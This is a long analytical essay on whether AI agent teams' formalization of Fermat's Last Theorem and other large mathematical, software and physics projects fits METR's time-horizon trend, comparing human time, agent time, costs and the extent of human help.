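*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen them by 28–47%.

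A more basic question is whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If doublings can differ this much within the range METR has tested, nobody can be confident how much difficulty each doubling adds between a few days and several decades.

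### Elapsed time, agent time and human time

The August run took eleven days of elapsed time. Its agent time, the total for all the agents, would be about 13,000 hours if there were fifty of them. Time horizons measure only human time, which is how long skilled people would need to do the same job.

Elapsed time, agent time and the time a human would need can differ greatly for the same theorem. The November repeat took 28.7 hours of elapsed time and, with 1,000 agents, up to 28,700 hours of agent time. Elapsed time fell by a factor of about nine and agent time may have doubled, while the human time needed to formalize the theorem stayed the same.

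METR says a time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. An agent with a 27-hour horizon might therefore need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 27 hours. An agent could also run for a month on a task that a person would finish in a morning.

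A time horizon is also based on a success rate, which we can't estimate from a single success. Without knowing how often the same team would succeed, we can't say whether the project is longer or shorter than the team's 50% time horizon.

Human time can also be misleading when people and models work together. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts wrote research reports with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, or about 120 hours. This estimate is useful for measuring how much the model helped, but it doesn't show that the model has a 120-hour time horizon, because the experts did part of the work.

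### Putting the whole proof on the scale

We can still estimate where the project would fall on the time-horizon scale if it counted as one long task. The published forecasts are in calendar years, so we have to assume the number of working hours. Buzzard at first expected the translation to take ten years. Two people working full time for ten years would put in 20 person-years, or 40,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. That would be 16 hours per page if the full proof is 2,500 pages long, the middle of Buzzard's range for its length.

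40,000 hours is about 1,480 times 27 hours, or 10.5 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a 40,000-hour horizon in about 38 months, or around January 2030. Agents completed the project in August 2026.

The estimate of 20 person-years could easily be wrong, so the table below includes two other assumptions. One is that each page takes a person a week. The other is that a person writes 100 lines of Lean a day and needs as many lines as the agents did, excluding boilerplate.

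| Assumption | Human time | Doublings from 27 hours | Months on trend | Average per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people for ten years | 40,000 hours | 10.5 | 38 | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| A week per page | 100,000 hours | 11.9 | 43 | 3 hours 23 minutes |
| 100 lines a day | 840,000 hours | 14.9 | 54 | 28 hours |

The last estimate is almost certainly too high, because about a fifth of the agents' lines were copies and a person would have had good reason to write something shorter. METR's remark about speed allows a rough check on all three estimates. If "several times faster" means three to eight times, the agents' 13,000 hours correspond to about 40,000 to 105,000 hours of human time, a range that includes the estimates in the first two rows. The check assumes fifty agents and counts the hours they spent on reviews and dead ends as productive.

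The projected date depends much more on the pace of improvement than on exact figures for the project's size or the current horizon. Making the project 21 times larger adds only 16 months, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in the 27-hour horizon would change the date by about four months. The older doubling time of seven months would put the date more than six years away.

The August agents also ran on an internal model, while METR's published list covers public models. If the internal model's time horizon was half of 27 hours, the gap would grow by one doubling.

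The run looks nearly impossible on this scale, however we adjust the numbers. If a model has a 27-hour horizon and the same value of β as in the worked example, the curve puts its chance of completing a 40,000-hour task at about one in 2,900. Luck is not a plausible explanation at those odds, so either a team of agents can do far more than its model's horizon suggests, or the proof was never a 40,000-hour task in METR's sense.

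### Do time horizons understate what teams can do?

METR's usual test puts an agent in a task environment and lets it work up to a limit on tokens and time. The August run used six billion output tokens, dozens of agents and a shared record of everything proved so far. These resources probably affected how large a project the agents could complete. A company with a thousand employees can complete projects that would take any one of them several lifetimes, so testing one employee for a week wouldn't measure what the company can do.

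The failed attempts support this reading, since their agents could prove theorems but couldn't keep the project coherent. The textbook formalizations by Meta and on Prove2Me support it too. They were much smaller than the August run, but their agents also produced far more connected work than a single agent's time horizon would suggest.

More agents and a better record help more with some kinds of work than others, though. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried. Fifty agents could test fifty possible causes at once, but they couldn't start on the tenth problem before solving the ninth. If teams had a longer time horizon in general, they should also do much better than single agents on tasks like this, and the August run provides no evidence that they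 do.

The Prove2Me agents rarely had to wait in this way, because they could build on a statement before anyone had proved it. A hundred agents could work at the same time on a chain of a hundred theorems, each depending on the one before. Few other projects allow this; builders, for example, need the ninth floor in place before they can put up the tenth.

The time-horizon trend probably understates what a team can do when a job divides into pieces with exact descriptions. That doesn't justify adding ten doublings to the model's horizon, because the August run did not make the same model any better at working alone on a bug that takes a person two weeks to find.

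### Was the proof really many short tasks?

METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on the problems in parallel. On this view, the formalization was about 29,500 fairly short tasks, most of them well within a 27-hour horizon. If the average theorem takes a person 3 hours 23 minutes, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have about a 90% chance of proving it in one attempt, based on the curve with the same β. Lean would reject failed proofs, and the agents could try again. Most of their output tokens probably went into this kind of work.

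METR's rule is about tasks that anyone can trivially split, such as a list of 1,000 separate problems. The formalization was not trivial to split, because somebody had to write 29,511 statements that were true, provable and strong enough for the theorems that depended on them. The definitions also had to serve several parts of the proof at once, as the definition of a Jacobian did for Mazur's and Ribet's arguments.

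In the published accounts, mathematicians had already split the proof into named theorems, and those into lemmas and steps. The agents split it further, writing about twelve statements for each of the 2,500 pages in the full argument. This took planning, which sometimes went wrong, as the false statements and the reorganization of the dependency tree on Day 7 show.

It is less clear that any agent had to plan on a large scale. An agent that splits a theorem into four lemmas needs to understand the theorem and those lemmas, but not the other 29,000 statements. Other agents can then split the lemmas in the same way, until many fairly small decisions add up to an enormous plan. Definitions are the exception, because an agent has to choose them with distant parts of the project in mind. Choosing definitions is therefore the best candidate for a long task in METR's sense, but the published excerpts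 focus much more on proofs and reviews.

The second reading therefore explains most of what the agents did. It is wrong only if it implies that the small size of the pieces makes the run unimpressive. The agents divided much of the work themselves, which is the important fact for someone deciding what to hand over to agents.

### How long would the hardest card take a person?

If every card was within the model's horizon, the run would easily fit METR's measurements. Knowing that the average card was within the horizon is not enough, because one card that no agent could prove or split would have stopped the whole project.

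The best-documented large card is the 7,300-line proof from Day 10, which an agent finished in 2 hours 16 minutes. A person would have to write about 2,200 lines a day to finish it in 27 working hours, which is implausible for difficult mathematics in Lean. At 500 lines a day, still a fast pace, the proof would take about 117 hours, or 15 working days. At 100 lines a day, it would take 584 hours.

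These figures probably overstate the difficulty. The agent reused the hard part of an earlier proof, and a person could have done the same. A specialist might also have found a shorter argument. In their plan, the agents estimated that the step would take weeks. That agrees with the line counts if they meant human working time, but their estimates were generally poor.

Even so, a proof like this doesn't conflict with a 27-hour horizon. With the β from the worked example, a model with that horizon would have about a one in six chance of completing a 117-hour task and about a one in thirty chance of completing a 584-hour task. Among tens of thousands of theorems, we would expect some successes of this size. The hardest cards may have been two to four doublings above the measured horizon, far fewer than ten and a half.

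A card can be hard without being long. Anthropic includes an excerpt from the morning of Day 5 in which an agent had to classify line bundles, a kind of geometric structure, on two lines glued together at several points. The agent got stuck using a geometric approach, then noticed that it could treat the same structures as algebraic objects over each line separately and join them using a theorem of John Milnor. The result matched a model it had already built. This is closer to METR's debugging example, because the agent's next step depended on knowing why the last one had failed. A specialist might have taken an hour or a week to see the solution, and we couldn't tell which from the number of lines in the final proof.

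Timing people on a sample of cards would be a much better test and would not be very expensive. Researchers could choose fifty cards at random, add the ten longest, and give each to two people who know Lean and the relevant mathematics. If the random cards took 3 hours 23 minutes on average, timing two people on each of them would take about 340 hours. The same model could then attempt each card six times, with the same files available. This would give a time horizon for proving theorems in Lean. It could be quite different from the one for software, since METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but different absolute horizons.

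If the model usually failed on the longest cards, the team must have succeeded through repeated attempts or by finding other ways to divide the work. If it usually succeeded, its horizon in this field was longer than 27 hours, and teamwork would explain less of the result. Researchers could also test planning by giving people and single agents a theorem with no list of lemmas and comparing how well each divides it.

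### When no program can check the answer

The 27-hour figure and the August run both come from work with checkable answers. METR's latest tests also include tasks that require more judgment, and the results are weaker. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff scored them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

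The models are getting better at such work. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these ratings can't be converted into hours, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities.

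The largest claimed gap is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons and got 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

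Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than that. With the β from the worked example, the 80% horizon would be about 7.6 hours, still 38 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Another possible reason is that some tasks employees give to AI are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Failures on those tasks would make the internal horizons look too short.

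Even a much smaller gap would be a serious problem for anyone planning a project like the August run in another field. A team can divide a large job into short tasks only if the agents can do them reliably, or at least find out which ones they got wrong.

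## Has anything like it been done again?

Anthropic repeated the formalization once, in November, with 1,000 agents that finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. These agents started with more of the work already done than the agents in the August run. Teams of agents at Anthropic and elsewhere have also completed other very large mathematical projects.

### The November run

Martin calls the November run a "toy experiment". It was meant to test whether agents could produce the proof with general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on the day it published the results.

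One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them to the helpers. Anthropic told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Beyond that, the agents had to decide for themselves how to organize the work.

They had to prove the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, 60 statements in all. For each one, they had to write a proof in Lean, build it and submit it to a shared copy of the project, where a grader checked it.

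Each agent worked in a sandbox, a small virtual machine with a shell, a file editor, Lean and Mathlib, but no internet access. A gateway connected the sandboxes only to the Claude model and to the team's shared code and database. The agents worked without human direction, but automated systems supervised them closely. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. People couldn't have done this much checking. If each agent had run one command a minute, for example, the team would have run about 1.7 million commands.

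The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left, each encouraging it to keep going. If they were evenly spaced, one arrived about every hour and a half. A timer could have sent them, so they hardly count as steering. But they may have mattered, since a lead that stopped early could have left 999 helpers without a plan. Repeating the run without the reminders would show whether the lead needed them.

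The team used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the August team. At Fable 5.2's public price, those tokens would cost $80,000 and the August team's would cost $240,000. The finished proof was roughly 1.9 million lines long, one-seventh the length of the August proof and shorter than Mathlib. Boilerplate and copied lines explain only part of the difference. Without them, the August proof would still have had about 8.4 million lines, more than four times as many as the November proof.

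### How 1,000 agents shared the work

The agents stored the proof in Git. Each agent had its own branch, a version of the project it could change without affecting the other agents' work, and could ask to merge finished work into the main branch. The main branch must have grown by an average of about 1,100 lines a minute.

The agents kept the rest of their shared information in a SQL database, which they used to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Martin's reasons for choosing SQL are that it organizes information flexibly, Claude can already use it well, and it can handle 1,000 agents writing at once.

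Simultaneous writing is a real problem for a team of this size. Suppose helpers 12 and 700 both see that lemma 37 is free and try to claim it at the same moment. If the task list is a text file, each helper may save a copy with its own name next to the lemma. The later copy overwrites the earlier one, and both helpers start proving the same lemma. With a database, helper 12 can send a command such as `UPDATE tasks SET owner = 12 WHERE id = 37 AND owner IS NULL`, which claims the lemma only if nobody owns it yet, and helper 700 can send the same command with its own number. The database processes the commands one at a time, so the second changes nothing, and the helper that sent it can see that it needs to look for other work.

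A database can't check whether a note is true, or whether two agents have posted the same lemma in different words. The grader gave the November team a record of the 60 main statements that was as reliable as Prove2Me's. For the smaller lemmas in between, an agent that doubted another agent's note could build the code and see whether Lean accepted it.

The lead can't have supervised the helpers closely. The run lasted 1,722 minutes, or 1 minute and 43 seconds for each of the 999 helpers. The lead could assign tasks in bulk through the database, but it had no time to follow each helper's reasoning. On average, each of the 60 statements took about 31,000 lines of Lean and the work of 17 agents, so somebody had to divide most of the statements much further. The helpers probably did a good deal of that planning themselves.

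With so many agents, the average one wrote only about two million output tokens, compared with 120 million in August if there were 50 agents then. Two million is still twice what a context window of a million tokens would hold, so even an average agent probably had to rely on notes or summaries at some point. But most agents in the November run had much less sustained work to do, so the run is better evidence that a large team can coordinate than that a single agent can keep going.

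### What the agents were given

In August, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem. For the November run, Anthropic gave the agents all 60 statements, each with a one-line description in ordinary language. It also gave them the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas the August agents had already proved.

The statements and definitions helped more than you would expect from their number. The August agents had to replace false statements and choose definitions that would work in distant parts of the proof. By November, Anthropic had a finished proof, so it could pick milestones and definitions that it knew would fit together.

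It is harder to say how much the 47 lemmas helped. They are a tiny fraction of the 29,511 theorems in the August proof, but each lemma already proved saves the agents from having to prove everything it depends on. That might be two or three simpler facts for a lemma about whole numbers, or thousands of theorems for one about Jacobians. Counting the theorems that the 47 depend on in the August dependency graph would settle the question.

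The model may have had another advantage. The August proof has been public since 4 September, two months before Anthropic published the November results. The agents couldn't download it from their sandboxes, but an early version of Fable 5.2 could have learned from it in training. The new proof is far too short to be a copy, but even a vague memory of which approaches had worked could have helped the agents avoid many dead ends.

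The November run therefore repeats only part of what the August agents did. It confirms that agents can divide 60 large statements into smaller ones and prove them all without a researcher's direction, but not that they could have got from the one-line goal to a workable set of milestones and definitions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model formalized the proof "in 30 hours". This could give the impression that the agents started from nothing, so Martin's word "reproduced" is more accurate.

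The people who designed the November run also knew the problem much better. Peng, who directed the August agents, is one of the five people who wrote Martin's post. The agents worked without his instructions during the run, but they may well have benefited from what he had learned in August about where such a project goes wrong.

### Why it was nine times faster

The table compares the two runs, again assuming that there were 50 agents in August.

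| | August run | November run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 264 hours | 28.7 hours | Down by a factor of 9.2 |
| Agents | 50 (assumed) | 1,000 | Up by a factor of 20 |
| Agent-hours | 13,200 | At most 28,700 | Up by a factor of at most 2.2 |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion | Down by a factor of 3 |
| Team's output tokens per hour | 23 million | 70 million | Up by a factor of 3.1 |
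| Each agent's output tokens per hour | 455,000 | 70,000 | Down by a factor of 6.5 |

The 28,700 agent-hours is an upper limit because some helpers may have started late, finished early or been idle for part of the run.

The November team finished in about a ninth of the time because it wrote a third as many tokens, at about three times the rate. Neither ratio depends on the guess of 50 agents. If the August team had needed only two billion tokens, it would have finished in 88 hours at its usual pace.

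More agents can explain the higher rate, but the gain is small for a team 20 times the size. An average November agent wrote about 19 tokens a second. With 50 agents, the August average would have been 126 tokens a second. That is a fast pace to keep up day and night, so there may have been more agents. With 90, the average would have been 70, still more than three times the November figure. According to Anthropic, the newer model generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, so the November agents must have spent much more of their time not writing, perhaps because they were waiting for Lean to check a file or for a task.

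The reduction in tokens has several possible causes. A better model makes fewer failed attempts and finds shorter arguments. Agents given good definitions and milestones waste less effort on statements that turn out to be false or useless. The harness may also have helped, because a file in an ordinary shared project can import the small lemmas that the August agents had to copy.

Two runs aren't enough to tell these causes apart. Between August and November, Anthropic changed the model, the harness, the number of agents and the starting material, and removed the researcher. The most useful further experiment would give the November team only the one-line goal and keep everything else the same. If the team still finished in two or three days, the better model and the larger team would account for most of its success. If it failed, the 60 statements and their definitions would seem much more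 important than the change of tools.

Controlled experiments on smaller tasks suggest that the gain from extra agents may not carry over to all other work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures on four benchmarks, with the same budget for each. Adding agents helped on tasks that divide into separate parts, but it could make the results much worse on tasks where each step depends on the last and the agents have to use many tools. The paper's formula for predicting team performance accounts for only about half of the variation in the results, so it can't reliably give the right team size for a new project.

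Formalization work is unusually easy to split among agents. If 20 times as many agents produced only about three times as much text per hour in formalization, a company should expect a smaller gain from adding agents to most other projects.

### Other theorems and other companies

The smallest comparable project, also Anthropic's, is a formalization of Vinogradov's three-primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The proof uses the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, which expresses the number of such sums as an integral and then shows that the integral is positive. Anthropic reports that its researchers had agents formalize the theorem in three days using three personal Claude Max plans, which anyone can buy. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me.

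Vinogradov's theorem needs far less background than Fermat's, so this experiment adds little evidence about how long agents can sustain a project. It is more relevant to who can run such a project, because a mathematician with two colleagues could afford the same setup. A large theorem would take them longer, though.

The largest project is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are the ones that can't be broken down, much as prime numbers can't be factored. The theorem lists all the finite ones: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen further infinite families, and 26 exceptions that belong to no family. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about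 100 mathematicians.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. That is more than three times the length of the August proof. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the project contains 2.05 million formal declarations, including definitions and theorems, and is organized around 100 milestones.

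Line count is a poor guide to how much mathematics a project covers. Axiom's proof has about 2,900 lines per page of the original. If the full argument for Fermat's Last Theorem takes 2,500 pages, the August proof has 5,200 lines per page and the November proof about 740.

Axiom's agents also had less reliable sources. Most of the problems they found in the literature were small, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but in 34 places the team had to depart more seriously from the published record. The largest departure concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. One of the errors had stood for nearly 40 years, according to 机器之心. The history of the classification made such problems likely. The mathematician Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one major gap was not closed until 2004, with a proof of 1,221 pages.

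Axiom's project was closer to research than either of the Fermat runs in two respects. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could trust the published argument when they got stuck, but Axiom's agents could not always do so. Axiom's project also produced a new result in group theory, which its agents helped construct.

Axiom's project is weaker evidence that agents can work independently, because Axiom's staff directed the agents and the company consulted several of the experts whose work the classification rests on. The repairs are evidence of the agents' ability only if the agents worked them out. A list of the 34 deviations, with who noticed each problem and who proposed the solution, would help show whether they did.

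OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations went beyond formalization, since there was no published proof to follow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, about 30 times the maximum for the November run.

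How much human help the agents had is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had something like the one-sentence route that Anthropic gave its November team, which can help a great deal on an open problem.

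New mathematics doesn't always come from enormous teams of agents. Binder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November working with internal Claude models.

Outside mathematics, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in which 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked on a shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

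| Project | Agents | Duration | Human role | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | Dozens | 11 days | A researcher gave occasional direction | Lean |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | No direction during the run, but 60 statements, definitions and 47 lemmas beforehand | Lean and a grader |
| Vinogradov's theorem | A team on three consumer plans | 3 days | Researchers chose the topic and supplied the plans | Lean |
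| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | In dispute | Computer-checked proof |
| C compiler | 16 | Nearly 2,000 sessions | A researcher set the task | Compiling the Linux kernel |

### What the successes have in common

In all of these projects, a program could check the result, but some checks were stronger than others. Lean verifies that a theorem holds in every case it covers, while a compiler that builds Linux correctly could still mistranslate some other program. Carlini's experiment therefore suggests that agent teams can also do large projects with a good but imperfect test, though with errors that the test doesn't catch.

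The work also divided into parts that different agents could do at the same time, and the agents usually had a common record of what was finished. This was Prove2Me for the August run and Vinogradov's theorem, Git and a database in November, and a shared codebase for the compiler. The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem suggest that a large team can't manage without a shared record, and no project in the table is a counterexample.

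The amount of human help varied much more, ranging from a researcher setting a task and leaving the agents to work alone, to a company's mathematicians directing them for 24 days. Together, the projects are strong evidence that AI can now complete very large, checkable projects in days or weeks. The evidence that it can do so without expert help is weaker and comes mainly from the two Fermat runs and the compiler.

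We also don't know how often such projects fail. Companies tend to announce their successes, and Anthropic has mentioned failures only when explaining how a later attempt succeeded. Even if we ignore those failures and treat the two Fermat runs as repeated trials of the same team, two successes out of two are weak evidence of how often it succeeds. A team that succeeds only 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding twice in a row. Three more successes with the November setup would raise that 22% to 55%, and each run would cost about $80,000 in output tokens.

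## Do Claude's physics results show the same ability on open problems?

The agents in the August run knew what they had to prove and had a published route to it. In an open problem, the answer is unknown. Sometimes people have a method that nobody has managed to carry through, and sometimes they still have to find one, which is most of the work. Between August and November 2026, Claude contributed to results on both kinds of open problem in physics and mathematics, with very different amounts of human help.

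### Nine loops from one prompt

On 7 August, the day the Fermat run began, Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a major problem in his former field. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4 gravitons, 2026), he wrote that he would start to worry once AI did something meaningful with scattering amplitudes, the formulas physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide.

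Physicists usually calculate an amplitude as a series of corrections called loops. Each extra loop makes the prediction more precise and the calculation far larger, and most calculations stop at two or three. One of von Hippel's problems was to find the six-particle amplitude to nine loops in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Lance Dixon, a professor at Stanford and the SLAC laboratory, had worked with various colleagues to extend the calculation from three loops in 2011 to a record eight in *An eight loop amplitude via antipodal duality* (Dixon and Liu, 2023).

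Von Hippel chose problems that seemed to need more computing power than academics have. He wrote that researchers could in principle solve them with known methods and enough computers, and that he would be impressed if an AI did so on an academic's budget. At the end of August, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had reached nine loops.

Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and others had developed. One writes down every function the amplitude could be and rules out those that break a law of physics, instead of calculating the amplitude directly. For example, suppose a function must have the form f(x, y) = ax² + bxy + cy², with a, b and c unknown. If swapping x and y makes no difference, then a = c. If the function is also zero whenever x = y, then a + b + c = 0, so b = −2a. One known value, say f(1, 0) = 3, gives a = 3, so the function is 3(x − y)².

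*Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes two ways Claude did the nine-loop calculation. In one, Claude applied the bootstrap to the amplitude itself, using ordinary Python tools. In the other, it first found a simpler quantity called a form factor, then converted it into the amplitude using antipodal duality, an unexpected relation between the two quantities. Dixon and Liu had used this relation at eight loops.

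The form factor had 1.85 million unknown coefficients, and the equations for them did not fit in memory. Claude used the duality to guess part of the answer in advance and added some symmetries, which left 76,000 unknowns. Storing every entry of a square grid of equations at eight bytes each would take about 27 terabytes for the larger system and 46 gigabytes for the smaller one, which one large machine can hold. Most entries are zero, so the real figures would be lower. The remaining rules left exactly one solution. On a single slice of the amplitude, the result has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

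### Run time, cost and financial ties

The prompt stated the problem in a sentence. A researcher then said that they were going to sleep and that Claude should report every four to six hours and continue unless told to stop. According to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), the team asked only for these progress reports after the prompt.

Both Chinese reports say Claude ran for several days. The direct route used the equivalent of 96 processors running for a week, so it would have taken about a week on a machine of that size. The whole effort can't have lasted much more than three weeks, since the challenge appeared on 7 August and Anthropic's physicists had an answer by the end of the month.

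Reports of the cost differ mainly because they count different things. 张 puts each of the two routes at $1,000 to $2,000 and the total at a few thousand. In *It Got to My Field* (4 gravitons, 2026), von Hippel puts the cost at "$1,000 or so", which fits 张's figure for one route. He says the language model accounted for at least 90% of the computing cost, which agrees with 新智元's figure of about $100 for the processors on the direct route.

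The model was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, just after the run. At its public price of $50 per million output tokens, $4,000 would buy at most 80 million tokens, about a seventy-fifth of what the August team wrote. The nine-loop result therefore took far less work than the August team's, with a roughly comparable model.

Von Hippel described the work in a guest post for Anthropic, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), and the company paid him for his time. He disclosed the payment in the post and explained on his own blog that he is a freelancer with no salary, and that he charged about the middle of the range he would have earned from journalism in the same time. He signed no agreement, and Anthropic asked only for clarifications and more scientific detail.

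The payment matters less than von Hippel not having seen the logs. He believes Anthropic's account mainly because nothing in it seemed outlandish to him, given what he expected of Claude Science, the company's system for researchers. He adds that the model is public, so other physicists will soon try similar problems and notice if the company exaggerated. This is reasonable, but until they do, the claim that nobody helped Claude along the way rests on Anthropic's word.

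### How far the check can be trusted

The evidence that the answer is correct is much stronger. Claude calculated it by two routes, and all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients matched. Such agreement is very unlikely to be chance, though one model wrote the code for both routes and might have made the same wrong assumption twice. Dixon then spent two weeks checking the result and confirmed it. His group had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023, so he knew where such a calculation could go wrong and had little reason to be lenient. The files are public, so others can repeat the check.

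Claude had no program like Lean to check each step, but the physics provided a partial check. When there are more equations than unknowns, a mistake in one equation usually leaves no solution, so Claude could tell that something was wrong, though not where. In the small example, miscopying the symmetry rule as a = −c would give b = 0 and f = 3(x² − y²). That function passes the three tests, so only a further condition, such as f(0, 1) = 3, would expose the error.

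Dixon compared the work to building a house of cards or baking a soufflé, because one wrong sign can ruin everything after it. In the August run, by contrast, an agent could fail to prove a lemma forty times without affecting any other part of the work. The nine-loop result is therefore better evidence than the August run that Claude can keep a long chain of dependent steps correct, which is the sort of work METR means by a long task.

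It is weaker evidence of originality. Von Hippel had thought the problem would need a new technique to get around the shortage of computing power, but he concluded afterwards that it did not. He described the method as a clear but difficult recipe that physicists had refined over several papers. The most inventive step in the published accounts, using the duality to shrink the equations, extended an idea from the eight-loop work.

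Another group got much the same result with people directing the work. He Song of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues posted the core data for two to nine loops on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. They built the framework themselves and used OpenAI's GPT-6 to calculate some of the constraints. Experts could evidently reach nine loops in 2026 with modest help from AI, so the new part of Claude's result was that it needed only a one-sentence prompt.

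Von Hippel's list also included a seven-loop calculation in a theory of gravity and an extra loop in the calculations used for gravitational waves or particle colliders. Success on the nine-loop problem is only weak evidence that Claude could do the others, because Anthropic could choose which challenge to answer and the others may not have as clear a procedure to follow.

### A calculation left unfinished since 2003

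Anthropic announced two results about black holes on 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic’s Says Its New AI Model Can Solve Black Hole Mysteries* (Dellinger, 2026). It described them more fully eight days later in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (Anthropic, 2026). Both results concern the search for a quantum theory of gravity.

One begins with a 1983 discovery by Stephen Hawking and Don Page, who studied a type of curved universe that behaves like a box with reflecting walls. If you heat such a box, it first fills with hot gas, and at a certain temperature the stable state suddenly becomes a large black hole. Physicists later found that some universes of this type have an equivalent description with no gravity, only interacting particles. In the best-known example, the particles obey the same N = 4 theory as in the nine-loop problem.

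When the particles interact strongly, the gravity description is simple and the change is abrupt. When they interact weakly, the gravity description is hard to use, and physicists have to calculate with the particles instead. In 2003 they set up a way to find out whether the change is abrupt there too. It comes down to a single number, b, in a formula for the energy near the transition:

F(u) = mu² + bu⁴

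Here u is zero in the gas and positive in the state that corresponds to a black hole, and the system settles wherever F is lowest. The number m is positive at low temperatures and falls through zero as the temperature rises. If b is positive, the lowest point stays at u = 0 until m reaches zero and then moves away gradually. If b is negative, the system can jump to a positive u before m reaches zero. For example, with m = 0.1 and b = −0.5, F is 0 at u = 0 but about −0.006 at u = 0.5, so the gas no longer has the lowest F. With b = +0.5, F at u = 0.5 would be about +0.056, and the system would remain a gas.

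The formula is simple, but b is hard to calculate because it combines the effects of many interactions in a curved space. Claude calculated it. *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a preprint of 7 November gives the value of b, the coefficient of u⁴. Reed (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems*, describes the transition as abrupt, which would correspond to a negative b.

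As in the nine-loop problem, physicists had set up the method and nobody knew the answer. A coefficient like this is harder to check than a Lean proof, because a plausible number can be wrong. The best test would be for another group to calculate b a different way.

### The limit of the modular bootstrap

The second problem concerns gravity in a universe with only two dimensions of space. It too has an equivalent description without gravity, a quantum theory on a circle. Each state of that theory has an energy E. The lowest energy is −c/12, where c measures how many ways the theory can vary, and black holes correspond to energies above zero. The question is how large the gap between the lowest energy and the next can be.

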